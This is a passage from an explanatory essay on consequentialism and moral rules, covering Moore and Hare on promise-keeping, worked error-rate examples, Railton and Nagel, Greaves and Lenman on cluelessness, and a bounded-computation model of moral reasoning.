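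He gives ethics the humbler task of finding which of a few likely options will generally produce the most good in the near future. He observes that nobody relies on forecasts beyond a few centuries, and that most people are content to look a few years, months or days ahead. Ignoring later effects is rational only if they will not generally change which option produces the most good.

Moore suggests why an act's distant effects might not outweigh its early ones. The early effects are large and concentrated, like the children's disappointment. As time passes, events depend more and more on causes that would have been the same whatever the father did, and his influence shrinks to slight changes spread over a wide area. Moore claims only that an investigation might establish this. Without such a proof, he says, we have no rational ground for calling one act even probably right and another wrong.

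If the premise holds, the rule of keeping promises is easy to defend. Promises help people cooperate to get the necessities of life, which they need whatever else they consider good. But this shows only that keeping a promise generally has better results than breaking it, and the father's case may be an exception.

Moore advises the father to keep the promise anyway. A rule that is useful in a large majority of cases is probably useful in this one, and the father knows too little about the effects of breaking it to conclude otherwise. He is also likely to be biased, because people seldom consider breaking a rule unless they strongly want something they would gain by it. Even if he is right to break the promise this time, other people may copy him without noticing what justified it, and he will find it easier to approve of breaking the next one. Moore is sure that exceptions exist, but he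 thinks we can never know which cases they are and so should never break the rule.

This applies only to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised, and Moore thinks there are few of them. In other cases, he tells people to weigh the goods directly and, in general, to prefer the nearer ones. He prefers them because they are more certain, not because they come sooner, so this is the adjustment for risk in the first section rather than time preference. He adds that work and care for our health, which are only means to other goods, already take up much of our time. People who always put off the goods themselves would spend their whole lives preparing for goods they never enjoyed.

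### The archangel and the prole

Hare asks when people should rely on rules like these and when they should calculate. He imagines an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. The archangel would not need rules because, faced with the father's choice, it would see all the consequences at once, consider the position of everyone they affect, and choose what is best for all of them together. Hare's other character, the prole, cannot think this way even when he has plenty of time, so he needs simple principles learned from other people. Hare believes that everyone resembles both characters, to a degree that varies with the person and the occasion.

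The principles have to be simple because people must learn them and then apply them to situations that are never quite alike. Hare compares this to driving, which nobody could do if he had to work out from scratch, at every moment, how to use the steering wheel and the brake. But somebody has to choose the principles, and decide between them when they conflict, as keeping a promise and being kind to a friend do here. Hare calls this critical thinking. Its aim should be to find the principles that, once accepted, lead people to act as nearly as possible as the archangel would.

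Hare argues that people who try to do critical thinking under pressure can easily "cook" it to suit themselves. Someone in trouble persuades himself that a lie will do him a lot of good and others little harm, when an impartial view would show that the indirect harm is much greater than the benefit. Hare cites no experiments, but those on wishful thinking support his claim better for a lie that averts a threat than for a promise broken in the hope of a pleasant afternoon.

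To make such cooking harder, Hare wants strong feelings to support the principles. A navigator can drop a rule of thumb without guilt, but a well-brought-up person feels guilty about lying even when he is sure he ought to lie. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He would feel guilty, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he did not. The guilt discourages him from claiming exceptions but does not rule them out.

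### Missed exceptions and false ones

Suppose that breaking a promise is right in 5 of every 100 cases in which people consider it. Someone who always keeps promises makes 5 mistakes. Someone who calculates the consequences each time, but is biased towards finding exceptions, recognises all 5 but also wrongly sees an exception in 20% of the other 95 cases, so he makes 19 mistakes. Only 5 of the 24 exceptions he claims are real, so when he feels sure that he has found one, he has about a 21% chance of being right.

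Someone who follows the rule makes fewer mistakes than the calculator, but misses real exceptions, whereas the calculator acts on false ones. The calculator does better only if missing a real exception does more than 19/5, or 3.8, times as much harm as acting on a false one. For example, if each missed exception does 10 units of harm and each false one does 1, following the rule results in 50 units of harm per 100 cases and calculating results in 19.

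When Moore argues for never breaking the rule, he compares how likely each method is to be right, but not how much harm its mistakes do. His argument is therefore too strong when keeping a promise could lead to someone's death. But as he points out, breaking a promise also sets a bad example, so a mistaken exception does further harm by leading people to break later promises.

Hare takes account of the size of consequences as well as their probability. He imagines that seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, for instance when a car catches fire and the belt traps an unconscious driver who would otherwise have been thrown clear. It is rational to wear one, and a person who refuses because he keeps thinking of the fire gives a rare case too much weight. The comparison with promises is inexact because a driver cannot know in advance which kind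 of collision he will have, while the father can look at the details of his case before he decides.

### The charge of rule-worship

In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked why anyone should keep a rule after working out that breaking it would have better results. He called doing so superstitious rule-worship. His objection assumes that the person has complete confidence in his own impartiality, which Moore and Hare think people should not have. The objection works against someone who would keep a rule even after Hare's archangel had told him to break it, but not against someone who keeps it because he knows that most of the cases that look to him like exceptions are not.

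Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, gives this reply a general form by separating a standard from a decision procedure. A standard determines which acts are right, and a decision procedure is a way of choosing what to do. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist judges his life by its consequences but makes each decision in whatever way leads to the best results. *The Alienation Objection* describes the strategy as adopting, or at least tolerating, motives that are not explicitly utilitarian. (Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that counts only well-being.)

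In Railton's example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is feeling low, although the fare could have helped pay for a well in a village without water. By the consequentialist standard, the trip may be wrong. But Juan might do less good over his whole life if he were the kind of person who always chose the well. He also accepts a limit on his devotion, because he would change how he lives if he came to think it morally indefensible.

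Thomas Nagel, reviewing Hare's later book *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, accepts much of this defence. He agrees that people should feel an overwhelming revulsion against torture and should not consider it case by case. But he finds it implausible that our repugnance at betraying someone who trusts us comes only from a useful upbringing. If Nagel is right, the father's relationship with his children gives him a reason to keep his word that does not depend on the general benefits of keeping promises.

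Nagel also objects that Hare lets ordinary people follow less demanding principles than a saint would, because they would reject stricter ones. Nagel thinks this lets their natural partiality override a standard that is supposed to be impartial. Self-interest can then influence which rules people adopt as well as which exceptions they see.

### Knowing when to calculate

Hare says there is "no philosophical answer" to when we should think like archangels and when like proles. It depends on each person's powers of thought and character, so we have to know ourselves. This advice is hard for the biased calculator to follow, since someone who overestimates the benefits of his lies may also overestimate his own fairness.

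He may do better if he decides in advance which cases to calculate. Suppose he calculates only when keeping a promise would put somebody in danger. Such cases make up 4 of every 100, and breaking the promise is right in half of them.

| Policy | Missed exceptions | False exceptions | Total mistakes per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep promises | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Always calculate | 0 | 19 | 19 |
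| Calculate only when someone is in danger | 3 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

He makes the fewest mistakes with the mixed policy, as long as he applies the test honestly. If he persuades himself that there is danger in another 10 cases where he ought to keep his promise, he will wrongly break it in two of them. That raises his total to 5.4 mistakes, slightly more than if he always kept his promises. A test that other people can check, such as whether someone needs an ambulance, is therefore safer than one that relies on his own estimate of the good he will do.

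Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise a more basic worry, that people may not be able to use consequentialism even to choose a decision procedure. The figures above depend on someone being able to tell which broken promises were right. But if the effects of breaking a promise continue for centuries, so do the effects of adopting a rule about promises.

### Consequences that do not fade

James Lenman used this ignorance to argue against consequentialism in a 2000 paper. Many important acts, such as killing someone or having a child, affect who will exist later. Those people affect who exists after them, and so on with no obvious end. *The Cluelessness Objection* describes a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. If the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, we can learn almost nothing from them about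 which act is better overall. Lenman argues that an adequate moral theory must be able to guide us, and that consequentialism cannot.

The course notes apply the argument to Hitler himself. By starting the Holocaust, he also changed which people would be born later, so if consequentialism were true, it would be almost impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly. Since we can obviously tell that he did, consequentialism must be false.

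In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves agrees with Lenman that effects do not reliably fade, and she gives an example that contradicts Moore's premise that they do. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, she delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of even a few seconds will almost certainly lead to a different child. Everything that child does then becomes an effect of helping the old lady, and the number of people whose identities depend on that help will probably grow with each generation.

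We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each as large as the pleasure of one picnic and each equally likely to be good or bad. On average, the total good and total bad will differ by about 80 picnics, because the typical difference grows with the square root of the number of effects. The chance that they cancel exactly is 0.8%. If the foreseeable effects favour the act by one picnic, the unforeseen ones will still reverse the result almost half the time. Greaves therefore accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

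### Simple and complex cluelessness

She denies that this prevents consequences from guiding us, because an agent can choose by expected value. For any story in which the picnic leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which the tour does. Suppose the father gives each story a probability of p, and the dictator would do L units of harm. The difference in expected value is

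(picnic − pL) − (tour − pL) = picnic − tour

where "picnic" and "tour" stand for the value of the foreseeable effects. The dictator drops out, however large L is. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and she thinks it is harmless.

Lenman had objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. In its general form, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each book has a cover of a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if you divide them into ten separate colours.

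Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. Medical researchers also rely on some form of indifference when they start from a "flat" prior, so rejecting indifference altogether would leave patients with no grounds for following their doctors' advice. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the correct restrictions. But the two stories about the dictator match in every detail, and she finds it intuitively clear that they should have equal probabilities.

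An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, also argues that high stakes we cannot see do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. It adds that what fundamentally matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it. Railton draws the same distinction, but Lenman's premise that a moral theory must guide us implies that the two questions are not so separate.

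Greaves thinks cases of complex cluelessness are more serious. In these cases, we have some reasons to expect one act to have systematically better unforeseen effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives away bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving those children also changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that this does more harm than good and that it does not. Outside funding for health services might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. We can't use the principle of indifference to cancel these arguments out, because they aren't symmetrical.

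Greaves tentatively suggests that a person in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a donation does 10 units of direct good, and its effect on population does either 50 units of good or 50 units of harm. If the probability of harm is q, the expected value of giving is

10 + 50(1 − q) − 50q = 60 − 100q

If the evidence allows any q between 0.3 and 0.7, this value lies anywhere between 30 and −10, while keeping the money is worth zero. A liberal rule permits both giving and keeping the money, because neither is better for every q in the range. A stricter rule forbids both, because each is worse for some q. Greaves prefers a third account, on which it is indeterminate whether either is permissible. She thinks this account best explains why the choice feels uncomfortable, while a choice between two equally good options does not.

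She also doubts that this discomfort proves much. People face competing reasons of the same kind when they choose a job or consider giving up caffeine, and most decide without feeling clueless. She says a rational person may also just need to settle on a single probability for harm, which would leave no special problem.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The line can be hard to draw. If the father gives a good tour, his friend may fly back from Australia next year and add slightly to global warming, while the picnic has no similar effect. Rules may be even harder to classify, because a whole society's habit of keeping promises probably affects its wealth and population in systematic ways. Choosing the rule may therefore be more like giving away bednets than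 helping one old lady.

In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Alan Hájek thinks that consequentialism that ranks acts by their actual results has worse problems than cluelessness, because its foundations are dubious. Greaves assumes that for any act, described precisely enough, there is a fact about which future would follow. Hájek considers three ways to rescue the theory. It could count only short-term consequences that are not too specific, use objective probabilities, or use probabilities that fit the agent's evidence. The short-term version would let the father stop where Moore stops, but he would still need a reason to ignore what comes later.

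### More people or more steps

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model an agent who could in principle work out the consequences but lacks the computing power. They represent a moral problem as a network of people or groups, with links between those who influence each other. Breadth, b, is the number of parties plus the number of links that the agent represents. Depth, H, is the number of steps ahead that it works out. Under a budget B, it can afford any combination for which

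αb + βbH^p ≤ B

where α is the cost of representing each party or link, β sets the cost of looking ahead, and p, which is at least 1, determines how fast that cost grows with depth.

For example, let α, β and p all be 1 and the budget be 120. If the father considers four people and the six links between them, b is 10 and he can look 11 steps ahead. If he considers eight people and 12 links, b is 20 and he can look only five steps ahead.

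Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a social network of five users. Two are extremists, two are moderates, and one connector links the two pairs. A moderator can sanction any of them. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads through the network and fades slowly. The scores below measure the total harm from polarisation and disagreement, so the best policy has the score closest to zero.

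| Steps ahead | No sanctions | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops polarisation from spreading to the moderates. One who looks ten steps ahead spares the connector because he foresees that resentment would spread through him to everyone. A moderator who treats the extremists and the connector as one group has to sanction all three of them or none, so he cannot choose the best policy however far ahead he looks. Representing three groups would be enough, since he could then treat the connector separately.

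Kanwal and colleagues interpret moral theories as different ways of allocating the budget. Utilitarians consider many people and look moderately far ahead. Contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object to an act, consider fewer people in more depth. Strict rules save effort by excluding some options before the agent evaluates them, though too many rules may leave no options at all. Virtue ethicists rely on trained habits instead of calculating at the moment of choice. On this account, two people with the same values can disagree because one considered more people and the other looked further ahead.

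Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures and say they are not arguing for any particular theory. But they measure every strategy in their model against a sum of welfare over time. This treats promise-keeping as a way to approximate the best total, so Nagel's first doubt about Hare applies here too. Someone who thinks the father owes his children the picnic would not accept that he and a utilitarian are approximating the same standard.

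The model also assumes away most of the difficulties in the father's case. Its agent knows how good every state is and how each state leads to the next, so it forecasts perfectly as far ahead as it looks. It also finds the best available plan without error or bias. Jiang and colleagues showed that looking further ahead can lead an agent with an inaccurate model of the world to make worse choices. The budget leaves out the effort of deciding how to use it, so the model does not solve Hare's problem of when to calculate. The cost formula is a simplification, since the number of plans to compare may grow exponentially with depth, as it does in chess.

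Finally, the model discounts the future. In the social network, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. This keeps the infinite sum finite, but it also assumes that distant consequences fade, which Moore thought needed proof.
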